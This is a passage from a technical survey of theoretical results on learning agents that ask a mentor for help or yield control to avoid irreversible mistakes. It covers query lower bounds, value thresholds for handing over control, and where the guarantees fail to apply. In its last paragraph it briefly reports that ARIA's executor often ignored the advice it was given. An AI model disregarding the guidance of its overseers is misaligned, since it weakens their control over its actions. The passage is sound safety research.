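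Each assumption supports a particular part of the argument. If the candidate policies are too varied, departures are no longer rare, as in the example with 10,000 sections. Without local generalization, a departure close to a familiar state can be fatal, so the agent must make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding all mistakes is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread states. The familiarity rule also needs accurate distances between states, because an agent that wrongly judges a state to be familiar may take a fatal action without asking.

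The bound also weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe the state. With ten, and again ignoring constants, it permits queries on 53 per cent of the steps in a million-step run, and lowering that to 1 per cent would take 10⁴⁴ steps. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation, and the paper describes it as not ready for practical use. Kosoy's bounds do not depend on dimension because they assume finitely many states. Kosoy's agent can also approach the best possible reward with a mediocre adviser, while the newer theorem guarantees only that the agent's reward approaches the mentor's.

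*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain for a reward of zero. Abstaining is safe but teaches the agent nothing. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every input is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would help. If inputs come from a fixed distribution and rewards change gradually, cautious exploration near familiar inputs achieves sublinear regret. A mentor therefore helps by providing information about states where experimenting would be too dangerous.

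### Yielding when the predicted value is low

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a method that doesn't require a measure of distance. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value, a discounted average of future rewards, is −1 or lower. With L at 99, this happens as soon as it assigns a 2 per cent chance to receiving −99 forever.

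In the Tower of Hanoi study, the agent asked for help when its predicted value was low, a rule that couldn't distinguish ignorance from distance to the goal. Ebtekar and Cohen's threshold is lower than any reward the task can give, so a long wait for a sparse reward can't trigger a request for help by itself.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, to learn what the mentor can achieve. Over time it matches or outperforms its best mentor at almost all steps, while the share of steps it hands over tends to zero. But the random handovers get longer. At a discount of 0.9, each lasts about 23 steps by the millionth step, so a mentor still acts about a fifth of the time. With a large enough L, the agent is also never the first to cause any event that a short program can recognise. This rules out simple catastrophes that the mentors avoid, but also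 beneficial actions that no mentor has tried.

No computer can run this agent exactly, because its beliefs cover every computable environment. For tasks of fixed length, *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out when a learned predictor would make the same decision to yield. The ideal value must differ from the threshold by more than (L + 1)b + ζ, where b bounds the error in the predicted probabilities of whole runs and ζ bounds the planning error. If L is 99, a prediction error of 1 per cent requires a margin of more than 1, which is half the distance between the threshold of −1 and the highest possible value.

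### The fewest queries that suffice

The bounds so far show that some algorithm can succeed with a certain number of queries, but a better one might need fewer. In *Ask to Learn*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the number of queries for tasks with finitely many states, actions and steps. Their learner has records of past attempts and never acts in the real task, but it can ask a collaborator about any state at any step. The collaborator picks an action using its own fixed policy, and a simulator returns the reward and the next state.

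The learner has to find a policy within ε of the best one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To do so, it needs enough data to rule out every alternative task in which its chosen policy would fall short by more than ε. Zhang and colleagues turn this requirement into a lower bound on the expected number of queries as δ tends to zero, and then into a simpler approximation. For one state with two actions and no earlier records, the approximation is

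queries ≈ (2 ln(1/δ) / b²) × (v₁/q₁ + v₂/q₂)

Here b is the difference in value between the actions plus ε, v₁ and v₂ are the variances of their rewards, and q₁ and q₂ are the collaborator's probabilities of choosing them. Suppose ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and the collaborator chooses each action equally often. The learner needs about 490 queries if the actions succeed 55 and 45 per cent of the time, and about 1,660 if they succeed 52.5 and 47.5 per cent of the time. If the rates are 55 and 45 per cent but the collaborator chooses one action only 10 per cent of the time, the learner needs about 1,360. If the collaborator never chooses one of the actions, the learner can't get the missing information from queries.

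The method gradually discards poor policies and directs its queries at the comparisons that are still undecided. Its query count matches the approximation up to logarithmic factors, but it uses the old records less efficiently and needs additional queries that depend on the size of the task. These matter less when the required accuracy is high. The match also requires the target to be achievable with the available records and collaborator.

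Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three simulations with 300 trials each. A version that reuses all its data certified a good policy after about 10,000 queries, while spreading queries evenly or sending them where data was scarce took 5 to 22 times as many. The gap was widest in a task where one early decision had lasting consequences, because an even spread wasted queries on states with nothing left to decide. However, the proofs cover a stricter version that doesn't reuse all its data, and that version needed 16 to 44 times as many queries as the one that does.

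They also simulated a choice between two cancer drugs for six types of cancer. The efficient version needed about 6,000 queries, roughly a third as many as the alternatives. The simulator drew its answers from only 116 cell lines, so testing both drugs on every line would have taken 232 measurements. The experiment therefore compares ways of allocating queries, but doesn't realistically estimate how many tests a laboratory would need.

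### How far the guarantees reach

The results depend on what the learner sees:

| | Answer to a query | Rewards the learner uses |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | The adviser acts for one step | Known in advance for every state |
| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's action | None |
| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | The mentor's action | None |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | A mentor acts for one or more steps | Seen at every step |
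| Zhang and colleagues | An action, its reward and the next state | From old records and queries |

Delayed reward can't slow learning for an agent that learns only from a mentor's actions. But the theorem for Markov decision processes guarantees little when reward is sparse. In the one-dimensional example, its bound allows a loss of about 1,000 over 10,000 steps. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, an agent that always fails loses at most 1 and so satisfies the bound.

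The argument behind the theorem gives a more useful result for that case. At any step, the agent's chance of being in a given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most the total extra risk. In the example, if the final state determines success, the agent's success rate is therefore at most about 0.1 below the mentor's. Long tasks are a greater problem for Zhang and colleagues' learner, because its worst-case number of queries grows with the cube of the number of steps. Doubling the length of the task multiplies that number by eight.

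None of these theorems covers Avraham and Mirsky's shared-control Q-learner. Their Strategy task contains a trap in Kosoy's sense, because choosing the wrong letter at the junction ruins the rest of the run. The Q-learner could learn to avoid the trap only because each run started over. The mentor theorems also apply to algorithms that ask in unfamiliar states, whereas the Q-learner explored at random and asked according to its Q-values.

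The black box's hidden first move is another obstacle, because two visits to the junction that look identical can require opposite letters. This violates local generalization even at a distance of zero. The theorem for Markov decision processes also assumes a Markovian reward, but the streak bonus is Markovian only if the state includes a counter. The mentor theorems measure regret against the mentor, so an agent could satisfy them by copying Avraham and Mirsky's expert, no matter how harmful its advice is.

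The theorems also don't cover ARIA, which learned from a few dozen tasks per benchmark. If ten numbers describe the state and constants are ignored, the mentor bound would allow a query at about three quarters of the nearly 800 decisions behind each SWE-bench table, so it would guarantee almost no independence. ARIA's 24 states are too coarse for local generalization because they can't distinguish a correct fix from a wrong one. The mentor theorems also assume that the agent takes the action the mentor names, but ARIA's executor often ignored the advice.
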